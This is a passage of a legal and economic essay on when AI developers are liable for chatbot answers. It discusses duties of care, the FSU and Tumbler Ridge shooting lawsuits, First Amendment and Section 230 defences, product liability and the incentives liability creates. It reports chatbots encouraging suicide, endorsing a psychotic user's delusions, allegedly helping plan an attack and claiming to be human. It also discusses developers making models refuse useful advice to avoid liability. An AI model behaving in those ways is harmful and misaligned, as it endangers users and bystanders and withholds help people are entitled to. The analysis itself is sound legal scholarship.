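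Courts already allow a similar inference about accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been careless, and many American states have a comparable rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests defining an AI malfunction either as behaviour that would be seriously unlawful in a human or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. The examples are extreme, such as a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself, or one that agrees with a plainly psychotic user that his mother is plotting to murder him.

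Ramakrishnan expects that victims of such extreme behaviour could usually find enough evidence of carelessness anyway. The main reason for the rule is that having to produce that evidence adds cost and uncertainty, which lowers the settlements victims can get and may stop some from suing. Claimants may also struggle to find an expert willing to testify. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the leading developers founded and staff many of the independent organisations that test models. Some probably still own shares in those companies, and their organisations depend on the companies for access to models.

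The rule should not apply to every wrong answer. Even a thoroughly tested model will sometimes be wrong, so one misread debt is weak evidence that the developer was careless. The rule also cannot create a duty where none exists, and the lack of a duty is the lender's main problem. It would help the cyclist more, because courts are more willing to find a duty when someone is physically injured. Telling a man he can drive, without warning him that his medicine causes drowsiness, also comes closer to violating a clear safety expectation than misreading a debt does.

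### The cyclist

The cyclist can probably rely on section 311, because the driver acted on the answer and anyone who tells a person it is safe to drive should expect a mistake to endanger others on the road.

A close human equivalent is a doctor who fails to warn a patient that a drug may affect driving, and American courts have disagreed about whether that doctor owes a duty to people the patient injures. In *Coombes v. Florio* (2007), the highest court in Massachusetts let a family sue a doctor whose patient had lost consciousness at the wheel and killed a ten-year-old boy. In *Kirk v. Michael Reese Hospital* (1987), the Supreme Court of Illinois rejected a claim by a passenger whose driver had taken prescribed drugs. The court feared that a duty to the general public would benefit an indeterminate class of people.

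The fear of indeterminate liability has less force here than in *Ultramares*. Drivers already owe a duty of care to everyone near the road, even though nobody can identify those people in advance, and one crash can injure only a limited number of them. A better reason for protecting doctors is that the threat of claims by strangers might influence what they prescribe. But the chatbot prescribed nothing, and the developer could have met its duty by training the model to mention drowsiness.

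The developer could not rely on its terms of use, because the cyclist never agreed to them. It could point to any warning on the medicine's packaging and argue that the driver would have ignored the same warning from a chatbot. That argument concerns causation, and it is weak if he asked because he wanted to know whether driving was safe.

The cyclist can also sue the driver, whose insurer may pay. But if the driver reasonably trusted the answer and fell asleep without feeling tired first, he may not have been careless. The developer would then be the only possible defendant.

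### Users who attack other people

When a user deliberately attacks someone, a victim suing the developer must overcome the general rule that people have no duty to control what others do or to warn of it. For example, a customer who overhears a threat in a bar and goes home without warning anyone commits no tort. Courts are reluctant to blame one person for another's crime, and violence is hard to predict. The Taskforce similarly thinks that an independent bad actor's misuse of AI breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm.

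American courts make exceptions for some special relationships, and the best-known concerns therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in California, told a psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months after making the threat.

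In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. That could mean warning the victim or calling the police.

The same court soon limited the exception in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980). A county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. Some courts rejected the exception altogether, including a Florida appeal court in 1991, though Florida now requires mental health professionals to tell the police about certain threats.

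### The Florida State and Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

Two groups of lawsuits concern whether a chatbot's developer owes a duty of care to strangers whom a user shoots. The first group concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A survivor claims that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it (Sutton 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

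The other group concerns Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff debated whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. She later opened a second account. Victims and their families say OpenAI was negligent for not reporting her conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

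British Columbia's government has also sued OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province alleges safety staff recommended contacting the police and OpenAI's leaders overruled them. The province wants compensation for costs including a replacement school and mental health care. Much of that looks like pure economic loss, so the province may have to overcome the rules limiting liability both for other people's crimes and for financial harm.

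OpenAI denies that it has the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). *Thompson* supports OpenAI's position if Van Rootselaar never indicated whom she might attack. A therapist also knows a few patients well and has professional standards for judging the danger they pose, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users.

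A duty to report every user the developer should have recognized as dangerous would be hard to carry out for a model with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose 50 of 500 million users will commit a serious attack in the next year. If a monitoring system flags 90% of them and one in every 10,000 other users, it will flag 45 attackers and about 50,000 harmless people, so fewer than one report in a thousand would concern an attacker.

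The claimants can answer that OpenAI staff had already examined this user's conversations and thought them serious enough to ban her. A duty that applied only when a company's reviewers judged a threat credible would produce far fewer reports. It would also fit the reasoning in *Tarasoff*, where the psychologist had recognised the danger.

The comparison with therapists does not cover every claim, because giving someone information that helps with an attack is an act, while failing to call the police is an omission. The province also accuses OpenAI of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). That claim does not require OpenAI to have had a therapist's relationship with the user, though the claimants would still have to connect ChatGPT's answers to her crime. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times, but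 that is better evidence that the company took care than that it owed no duty.

News reports up to 8 December 2026 mention no ruling on duty in either group of cases. A federal judge's order of 3 December in the Tumbler Ridge cases concerned only how much of the chat records the public could see. OpenAI has argued that the victims' cases belong in British Columbia because courts there are best suited to decide questions of local law and policy. If the judge agrees, Canadian courts would probably decide what the company owed the victims, and they would not have to follow *Tarasoff*.

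## Whether a model's answer is speech, a product or neither

OpenAI has defences besides the lack of a duty to warn in the lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting. A woman whose husband died in the attack has had to argue that the First Amendment, which stops the US government from restricting speech, does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If the amendment protects ChatGPT's answers, a claim may fail even where negligence law would recognise a duty of care. Section 230, a federal law about online services, can have the same effect. Treating a model as a product helps claimants, because the maker of a defective product may have to pay for injuries even if it was careful.

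### Does the First Amendment protect an answer?

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court set aside a $500,000 award to an Alabama official over factual errors in a newspaper advertisement. Tone explains that the Court treated an award of damages as an exercise of state power, even in a lawsuit between private parties, and feared that large awards would make people censor themselves.

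*AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, gives two reasons why the First Amendment protects a model's output. One is the public's right to receive information. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American reader, so it did not matter whether the Chinese publisher had First Amendment rights. In an earlier case, the Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller who had stocked an obscene book, because a shop legally responsible for every book would stock fewer, and its customers would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold thinks liability would restrict what people can learn from AI in the same way.

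The other reason is editorial control. A developer chooses a model's training data, its objectives and the limits on what it will discuss. Barthold compares these choices to a newspaper editor's, which the First Amendment protects.

Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, replies that when a model produces text, nobody with constitutional rights is communicating. The model has no such rights. Salib thinks the developer does not speak through the model, just as a parent does not speak through a child, because the model can express almost any opinion, including many that the company has never considered or would reject. The words are not the user's either, since people ask questions to get something they did not already have.

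Salib does accept that people have a protected interest in reading a model's output, and that some use it to produce speech of their own. So he and Barthold disagree more about how much the First Amendment protects than about whether it applies. Barthold would apply the strictest constitutional test to most restrictions on what models can say, while Salib would apply less strict ones.

Barthold's argument about readers is the better of the two because it does not depend on finding a human author. But in the tax case, the reader is the decorator who is suing. Her claim would not restrict what she can read, and the false figure was of no use to her. Other users also have an interest in the outcome, because a developer that fears claims may stop answering tax questions. The bookseller's case supports that worry, but it is a stronger argument against liability for every error than against a duty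 of reasonable care.

The editorial argument could also weaken a developer's defence in England. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce doubts that developers make statements to users, which helps a developer facing a claim for negligent misstatement. But the developer would find it harder to argue in England that its model's answers are not its statements if it had already told an American court that they express its own choices.

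A person harmed by a model's answer can win a claim even if the answer is protected speech. American courts have long made auditors, doctors and lawyers pay damages for careless words. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency had wrongly told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt. The Supreme Court upheld an award of damages for defamation, partly because the report concerned a private matter and went to so few people. The decorator's answer went to one person and concerned her own tax. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, takes a similar position for AI generally. The First Amendment gives a developer a much stronger defence when its model explains a political theory or describes edible mushrooms to anyone who asks.

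### What *Garcia* decided

The first prominent American ruling on these questions came in a lawsuit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III, aged 14. He died in February 2024 after months of conversation with Character.AI chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, so Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

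In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Conway first held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The company then had to show that its chatbots' output was speech, which it tried to do mainly by comparing the chatbots with characters in video games and people on social media. Conway wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM is a large language model). She drew on a 2024 case about social media, in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett had asked whether any human chooses to exclude a particular message when a platform tells an AI to remove "hateful" posts and the AI decides which posts those are.

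At that stage, Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. She left the question open, and the company could have raised the argument again with more evidence.

Bambauer makes two good criticisms of this reasoning. A film studio that gives audiences exactly what they want is still engaged in speech, so it should not matter that a chatbot adapts to its user. And later in the same order, Conway herself referred to the "ideas or expressions" within the app.

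That phrase comes from Conway's ruling on product liability, which Bambauer thinks is correct. Conway allowed the product claims only where they concerned defects in the app rather than its ideas or expressions. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and chatbots that stuttered and claimed to be real people. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out that she treated the app as a product for these claims without deciding that it was one.

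The ruling on duty is the most useful part for people injured by a chatbot's advice. Garcia argued that the company had a special relationship with her son, but she could not cite any authority for a duty based on the company's control of its own chatbots. Conway found a duty anyway, under a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk of harm must take precautions. The rule comes from a case about a man injured when his digging machine hit a buried power cable. Garcia had alleged that the company knew the risks when it released the app, and it was able to control them. The man in the symptom case could make the same argument about a chatbot that nobody had tested on heart attacks.

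Google remained in the case partly because Garcia alleged that it had made a component of the app. She said Google had contributed the underlying model and provided computing services the app needed to work. On this theory, a developer that supplies a defective model to another business could be liable for injuries caused by that business's app.

No appeal court reviewed any of this. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the case, allowing 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the lawsuit (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The agreement covered the company, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Other judges may consider Conway's order, but it does not bind them.

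### Who wrote the answer?

Section 230, passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for what other people post. If an accountant posts a wrong tax threshold on Facebook, a reader may be able to sue the accountant but not Facebook. The protection covers only information from "another information content provider", and the law defines a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

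That definition is a serious obstacle for developers, because nobody else wrote the sentence telling the decorator not to charge sales tax. Reason magazine reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees that the law does not protect AI output, but it calls the question hotly debated.

The best counter-argument is that a model rearranges other people's writing in response to a user's request. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's software had shortened a web page's text in a way that seemed to connect a man with a case of child indecency. A federal appeals court protected Google because the words came from somebody else. The argument is strong for a chatbot that searches the web and accurately quotes a page with an outdated threshold. It is much weaker when the model composes a sentence that appears on no web page, and weaker still when the answer is wrong despite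 accurate sources.

An opinion piece in Live Science describes a Munich court making much the same distinction under German law. A system that only points users to sources keeps the broad protection of a search engine, but one that combines claims into a single authoritative answer carries duties of care.

The closest American ruling concerns advertisements. Investors said they had lost money on Chinese penny stocks after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta offered advertisers a tool that took a message, such as a promise of huge weekly returns, and generated new text and images around it. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the claim under Section 230 because, although the scammers had supplied the idea, the resulting language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a related case brought by people whose endorsements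 scammers had faked in investment ads, because they complained only that Meta's software had helped to spread the scammers' own ads. In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) writes that *Bouck* can be read to mean that newly generated text falls outside the law's protection, unlike text that a model copies word for word.

In *Bouck*, Seeborg also let the negligence claim continue without a special relationship, because Meta had allegedly done more than "sit idle". That reasoning addresses the rule about failing to control other people, but not the separate rule about pure economic loss, even though the investors had lost only money. Meta also said that software, not people, had reviewed the ads. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not plead ignorance. This is close to Wills's proposal about what a company knows,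 though Goldman finds the judge's treatment of the problem superficial.

In June, Seeborg dismissed the investors' case for another reason. To get around Section 230, they had argued that Meta itself made false statements, but a 1998 federal law bars large group claims under state law over false statements connected with buying nationally traded shares. Another judge dismissed two similar cases in July. People who buy shares relying on a chatbot's false statement could face the same obstacle if they sue together.

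Developers have good reason not to raise Section 230 as a defence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* explains that they want judges to treat their models' output as speech and their companies as protected online services, but could lose both defences if a court ruled against them. Character.AI never raised Section 230 against Garcia (Fortune, 2025). Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that most early chatbot lawsuits concern design and foreseeable risks, and that judges have dealt with them without discussing Section 230.

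Section 230 also protects defendants less than it used to. In August 2026 the federal appeals court for California and other western states ruled that it is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, consider this a severe loss because the law's main benefit was ending weak cases before they became expensive.

### When a defect is enough

A claimant who relies on strict product liability must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused an injury, but not that the maker was careless or had any relationship with the claimant. Florida extended this protection to bystanders in 1976, in a case involving a tractor company, so a cyclist hit by a car with faulty brakes can sue the carmaker directly.

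Strict liability rarely covers pure economic loss, so it would not help the decorator or the lender. It could help the man with chest pain and the cyclist in the bystander case, but only if the law treats a model that gives advice as a product.

American courts have usually refused to treat words as products. The judges in the mushroom case distinguished a book's paper and binding, which can be a defective product, from its ideas, which cannot. Tone gives the example of a book that explodes when opened. Another federal appeals court reasoned similarly when a mother blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for her son's suicide.

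Tone also explains why the law treats cars differently. A buyer cannot inspect every part of a car, so society makes the manufacturer pay for defects, whereas readers can judge ideas for themselves. This argument is persuasive for stories and opinions but less so for the symptom case, because the man could not inspect the model or his own heart. The strongest reason against strict liability is that no model will ever answer every medical question correctly, so a rule that treated each wrong answer as a defect would make even the most careful developer liable whenever a wrong answer harmed a user.

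A court could avoid that result by asking whether the model as a whole is unsafe. A medicine is not defective merely because one patient suffers a side effect. Likewise, a single missed heart attack would be evidence of a defect but not proof. Judges would have to compare the model's error rate with what users expect or with what a better design could achieve. The second comparison, which many American courts use for design defects, comes close to asking whether the developer was careful. Adam Raine's parents rely on the first comparison in their lawsuit over his death, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026)).

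Conway's distinction in *Garcia* between an app's defects and its expressions works well for a missing age check but badly for medical advice. A model's tendency to reassure people with chest pain results from how the developer trained it, but appears only in the model's words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning would turn almost any bad answer about symptoms into a design defect. A safer claim would be that the app lacked a separate check for emergencies, much as a machine might lack a guard.

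### The horseradish tip

European judges faced a simpler version of the problem in *VI v Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had published a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain, and had mistakenly told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She claimed €4,400 from the publisher under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products.

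The EU Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The directive covered physical goods, and the advice was a service unrelated to the paper it was printed on. The Court reasoned that extending strict liability to such advice would undermine the distinction between products and services. The reader could still bring a fault-based claim under national law, in which the publisher's care would matter.

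The EU has since replaced the 1985 directive with Directive 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive defines software as a product, including software used over the internet. One of its recitals, which explain the rules and help judges interpret them, gives AI systems as an example of software and treats their providers as manufacturers. But the same recital states that information is not a product, and that product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

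A chatbot's answer could fall on either side. A developer would compare the app to the newspaper and the answer to the horseradish column, arguing that the software worked as intended and the harm came from information the reader chose to follow. The recital on information seems to preserve that distinction.

The claimant replies that *Krone* depended on the advice being separable from the thing that carried it. The newspaper would have been the same object if the column had said "minutes". A chatbot's software generates the answer itself, so a dangerous answer is evidence of how the software works. The directive also counts some digital services as part of a product, and its recitals give the example of live traffic data for a navigation system. If wrong traffic data can make a navigation system defective, wrong information about chest pain could arguably make a health app defective too.

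The claimant's argument is stronger when the software's main purpose is to assess the user's condition. A general chatbot asked to explain rheumatism looks more like the newspaper. The symptom case falls between these two, and the directive's wording does not settle it.

If the man's claim did qualify, he would have several advantages over a claimant in negligence. The developer could not exclude its liability through its terms of use. A court could order it to disclose evidence, and would presume a defect if it refused or if the product had obviously malfunctioned. But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. According to its recitals, pure economic loss does not by itself create liability, so the directive would not help the decorator even if the case arose in Vienna instead of New York.

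### Software without a box in England

England still has its own version of the older European rules, the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The Act imposes strict liability for defective products, but defines a product as "any goods or electricity". The definition includes components, so the manufacturer of a glucose monitor could be liable if a model built into it made it faulty. A chatbot that people use through a website probably doesn't count as goods.

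The best-known authority is a 1996 case about a computer program that cost St Albans council more than £1 million by overstating the number of people liable for a local tax. Sir Iain Glidewell said in the Court of Appeal that a disk is goods but the program on it, considered separately, is not. He was discussing the law on sales, not the 1987 Act, but judges have generally treated software that way since.

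Glidewell also imagined a car repair manual whose instructions would wreck the engine. He thought the instructions were part of the manual and that the seller would have supplied defective goods. His view is almost the opposite of *Krone*, although a buyer's contractual right to a usable manual differs from a stranger's right to compensation for injury. His example shows that judges do not always separate information from the object that contains it.

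The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, announced a review of the 1987 Act in 2025, partly because of AI and software. Until Parliament changes the Act, the man in the symptom case would almost certainly have to rely on negligence in England. The duty of care therefore matters more there than in countries that apply the new directive.

### Bills that would settle the label

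Several American bills would decide some of these questions. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Companies could not remove these rights through their terms of use. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so, unlike ordinary product liability, it might help the decorator.

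The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January. Hawley also proposed a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, as Fortune reported, but Congress did not pass it.

The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. In early December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That wording fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer or cheats someone out of money. The cyclist would have to persuade a judge that telling a driver he is safe to drive counts as an action against other people on the road.

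Some states have focused on professional advice. Since August 2025, Illinois has banned companies from offering AI therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. New York's Senate Bill 7263, still pending in March 2026, would go much further by barring chatbot operators from letting their chatbots give substantive advice that a person would need a licence to give, in fields such as medicine and law. Users could sue for their losses, and telling them that they were talking to a machine would be no defence.

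Barthold argues that sweeping bans on expert advice from AI restrict speech based on its content and would fail the strictest constitutional test. That objection is stronger against the New York bill than against a duty of care, because the bill can apply even when the advice is correct. A chatbot could break the rule by correctly telling the man in the symptom case that he was probably having a heart attack, but it would comply if it refused to discuss his chest pain.

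## How liability affects care and the supply of advice

New York's bill would give developers a reason to stop their models from giving professional advice. A duty of care requires much less, but it also raises the cost of giving advice. Economists therefore ask whether a duty leads advisers to take the precautions that are worth their cost, and whether they respond by giving less advice than people need.

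### When is more testing worth the money?

Suppose a model gives ten million answers a year and 2% of them, or 200,000, are wrong. The developer could spend $3 million on extra tests and on fixing the faults they reveal, which would halve the error rate and prevent 100,000 wrong answers at a cost of $30 each. If a wrong answer does $50 of harm on average, the extra work prevents $5 million of harm and is worth the cost. If the average harm is $20, it prevents only $2 million, and society is $1 million better off without it.

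These figures measure social harm, which is everyone's losses from a wrong answer minus any gains to other people. A self-interested developer instead compares the cost of testing with the money that testing would save or earn it. Liability can bring the developer's decision closer to the one that is best for society. The economic case for limiting a duty of care is that too much liability can make the developer too cautious.

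### Benefits that advisers cannot charge for

One argument for limiting liability comes from William Bishop's 1980 article *Negligent Misrepresentation through Economists' Eyes*. Bishop pointed out that people who produce information often cannot charge everyone who benefits from it. Palmer's *Liability for Negligently Performed Financial Services* applies the point to auditors, valuers and solicitors. If they must compensate everyone who loses money through their mistakes but can collect fees only from their clients, they bear the full cost of their work and receive only part of its value.

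Suppose an audit costs $80,000 and the client will pay up to $100,000 for it. Outside investors who read it gain $60,000 from better decisions but lose $30,000 from the auditor's occasional mistakes. The audit leaves the auditor, client and investors a combined $50,000 better off. But if the auditor has to cover the investors' losses, its costs rise to $110,000, which is more than the client will pay, so the audit doesn't happen.

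This can happen even under negligence law. In theory a careful auditor pays nothing, but employees have lapses and courts make mistakes, so even a well-run firm expects to pay some claims. The argument is still much stronger against strict liability, where care is no defence.

Limiting liability only roughly makes up for the fees that advisers cannot collect. Palmer calls the ideal limit "intractable in the abstract" and proposes a simpler rule. An adviser would normally owe a duty to anyone it charged or could have charged, even indirectly, if it could foresee how its work would affect them. The bean weighers in *Glanzer* fit the rule because they could have included the cost of protecting the buyer in the price they charged the seller.

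Under this rule, the developer would owe the decorator a duty even if she used a free version, because it could have charged her. It would probably owe the private lender no duty, because he paid nothing and the baker's flat subscription costs the same whether or not she forwards the answer.

Ramakrishnan thinks uncollected benefits matter even more for AI because people use the same model for so many purposes. The economist Steven Shavell and the law professor Gabriel Weil answer arguments of this kind by proposing to keep full liability and have the government subsidise useful activities. Ramakrishnan responds with the example of a user who asks a model for code that a malicious person could use to harm someone. Full liability would still give the developer a strong reason to make the model refuse, however large the subsidy, even if this user probably has a harmless purpose. Only a subsidy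 tied to particular kinds of answer would change that, and it would be very hard to run.

### Losses that are somebody else's gain

Bishop argued in *Economic Loss in Tort* (1982) that some financial losses are transfers, like the lunch sales that move to another café when customers avoid Porter Ranch. If a developer has to pay for all such losses, it may spend more on preventing them than they cost society.

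Gergen (2011), in *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract*, describes how a Google program in September 2008 picked up an undated news story about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy and gave it a current date. An employee of an investment research firm passed on a summary without reading the story, and Bloomberg broadcast the news without checking it. United's shares fell from $12.30 to about $3 in 37 minutes, partly because of automatic trading, and reopened at $10.92 after the company denied the report. Anyone who sold at $4 lost nearly $7 a share, which the buyer gained.

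Palmer illustrates the argument with a $100,000 loan. A bank can check the borrower's finances thoroughly for $1,000 or less carefully for $500. There is a 10% chance that the borrower is in serious trouble, and the cheaper check misses 20% of such cases, which leaves the investor with a 2% chance of losing the whole loan. The thorough check costs $500 more but saves the investor $2,000 on average. But if the investor lends to a failing company, the money goes to the company's other creditors, so for society the extra $500 appears to be wasted.

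The decorator's loss is also mostly a transfer. Her customers paid less because she left out the tax, and the government keeps the penalties. The loss to society is mainly the time she and the tax authority spend sorting out the bill, plus any damage to her business if she can't pay.

But the argument about transfers has serious weaknesses. Bad information also leads people to waste labour and materials. A baker who borrows in reliance on a false assessment may buy ovens for a business that is about to close. People also spend money protecting themselves from transfers. Palmer compares this with theft, which moves a car from one person to another but also leads owners to buy locks. If advisers owed no duty, investors would pay for their own checks, which the New Jersey judges in *Rosenblum* called "so much sand in the economic machine".

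Gómez and Ruiz (2002), in *The Plural -and Misleading- Notion of Economic Loss in Tort*, think Bishop's argument explains lost sales well but not financial losses in general. They say that applying it consistently would probably mean never compensating people for lost wages, even when a careless driver had injured them. They add that Bishop later relied on several economic reasons. Rizzo (1982), in *The Economic Loss Problem*, complained that Bishop's 1982 article was so heavily qualified that its basic argument was hard to follow, and that it did not separate explaining the law from justifying it.

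Gergen accepts that the economic reasons have force but considers another reason more fundamental. The people who sold United shares had no claim because Google, the research firm and Bloomberg had not invited them to rely on the report when trading. A developer that offers to answer tax questions would find it harder to argue that it had not invited the decorator to rely on its model's answer.

### Three possible duties

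The table applies the testing example to two subjects. In the first, a model gives travellers wrong information about visas. Some miss their flights, leaving their seats and hotel rooms empty. In the second, a model wrongly tells shoppers that a shop has closed, so they travel further and the shop's rivals gain most of what it loses. Each model gives ten million answers, and the same $3 million of testing would prevent 100,000 errors.

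| | Visa answers | Shop answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss to the user | $40 | $15 |
| Average loss to other people | $20 | $45 |
| Average gain to other people | $10 | $40 |
| Social harm per wrong answer | $50 | $20 |
| Is the testing worth $3 million to society? | Yes | No |
| Liability avoided by testing if there is no duty | $0, so no testing | $0, so no testing |
| Liability avoided if the duty covers everyone who loses money | $6 million, so it tests | $6 million, so it tests |
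| Liability avoided if the duty covers users only | $4 million, so it tests | $1.5 million, so no testing |

A careless developer would pay only for the 100,000 errors that testing would have prevented, because the other 100,000 would have happened anyway. The table is also based on the assumptions that everyone with a claim brings it and that courts find a developer careless when testing would have cost less than the losses its duty covers. If a court subtracted the rivals' gains from those losses, it would not find the developer careless for leaving the shop answers untested. But a judge hearing the shop's claim would seldom have evidence of those gains.

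The duty to users gives the right result for both subjects only because of the numbers chosen. If wrong visa answers cost users $25 and other people $35, the social harm would still be $50, but testing would save the developer only $2.5 million in users' claims. The developer would therefore skip tests that were worth buying. A duty to users works best when they bear most of the real harm, which is more likely with a private answer than with a published balance sheet.

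The number of people who claim could matter more than how far the duty extends. If only one person in ten claimed, the developer would have reason to spend $600,000 on visa testing under the wide duty and $400,000 under the narrow one, both far below $3 million. A legal duty may therefore change little unless people with small losses can sue together.

A developer that expects too much liability may stop its model from answering questions on a subject. Suppose each correct visa answer saves its user $3 worth of time. If the model stopped answering visa questions, users would avoid $10 million of harm but lose $29.4 million worth of time.

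Even under an ideal duty of care, a developer that runs the tests pays nothing for the $5 million of harm done by the remaining 100,000 wrong visa answers, so it need not count that harm when deciding how widely to offer the service. Economists use this point to argue for strict liability. In a 2026 manuscript, Weil argues similarly that negligence law cannot cover dangers from advanced AI that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing a dangerous product can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court, for example, has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take.

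### Subscriptions, advertising and reputation

Developers can collect more of the value of their advice than Bishop assumes. An auditor cannot easily charge a stranger who reads an audited balance sheet, but a developer can charge each person who opens an account. Businesses that pay by usage also pay more as they find more uses for the model. This weakens the case for protecting developers from claims by their own customers.

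Under a flat subscription, the developer earns nothing extra when the decorator asks about tax, but it takes on the risk of a claim. If its model refuses all tax questions, she may keep paying because she also uses it to write letters. The developer can therefore charge for much of the service's value and still have too little reason to let the model answer the riskiest questions.

Advertising lets developers earn money from people who pay nothing, but the revenue depends on how much people use the chatbot rather than on its accuracy. A wrong answer that satisfies the user can be shown with just as many advertisements as a right one. Accuracy increases revenue mainly if it keeps people coming back.

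Goldberg (1988), in *Accountable Accountants*, puts more trust in reputation. Carelessness damages an accountant's reputation, so accountants have a reason to take care even if outsiders cannot sue them. Outsiders who want more protection can pay for it, for example by making a borrower buy a bond that pays out if the audit was negligent. Goldberg expects most to decide that such a guarantee is not worth the price. Most of Abbey National's house buyers likewise turned down the more expensive report that came with liability.

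Palmer replies that outsiders rarely arrange protection because each loss is unlikely and bargaining is expensive, so their failure to buy it doesn't show that they would reject it at a fair price. This argument is stronger for the decorator than for the private lender, who was already negotiating a $200,000 loan.

Reputation also depends on people discovering mistakes. If each user in the testing example pays $200 a year, 15,000 of the 100,000 people who would get wrong answers without testing would have to cancel for the lost fees to equal the cost of testing. If each would have stayed for three years, 5,000 cancellations would be enough. That many is plausible for an error that makes people miss a flight. The decorator, however, may keep recommending the chatbot for two years before her tax bill arrives. A developer concerned about its reputation therefore has the least reason to test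 subjects where mistakes stay hidden longest.

### Evidence from doctors, vaccines and auditors

Studies of doctors provide the closest evidence on how professionals respond to liability. In a 1996 study, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared older Americans with serious heart disease in states that had reduced doctors' liability, for example by capping damages, with similar patients in states that had not. Reforms that directly reduced liability lowered hospital spending without noticeably increasing deaths or complications. This suggests that some of the earlier care was defensive, given to avoid lawsuits rather than to help patients.

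Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the American military, where active-duty members could not sue over negligent care at military hospitals but their families could. They also studied hospital closures, which pushed patients into civilian hospitals where everyone could sue. They found suggestive evidence that doctors provided less inpatient care when patients could not sue, with no measurable harm to patients' health.

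According to both studies, liability can make advisers spend money without improving results. But the doctors had years of training, licences and professional standards to keep them careful. A developer releasing an untested model starts from a much lower level of care, so its first tests might prevent far more harm than a doctor's extra scan. Doctors or their hospitals can also often charge for the scan, whereas a developer pays for its own tests. The developer's least expensive way to protect itself may be to make the model refuse or add warnings, which shifts the burden to the user.

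Vaccines provide evidence of how liability affects supply. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability probably drove some useful vaccines off the market, and cites research suggesting that a law shielding manufacturers revived the industry. Several new vaccines followed, and prices became somewhat more stable. But vaccine makers faced strict liability as well as negligence claims, so this history is better evidence about the dangers of strict liability than about a duty of reasonable care.

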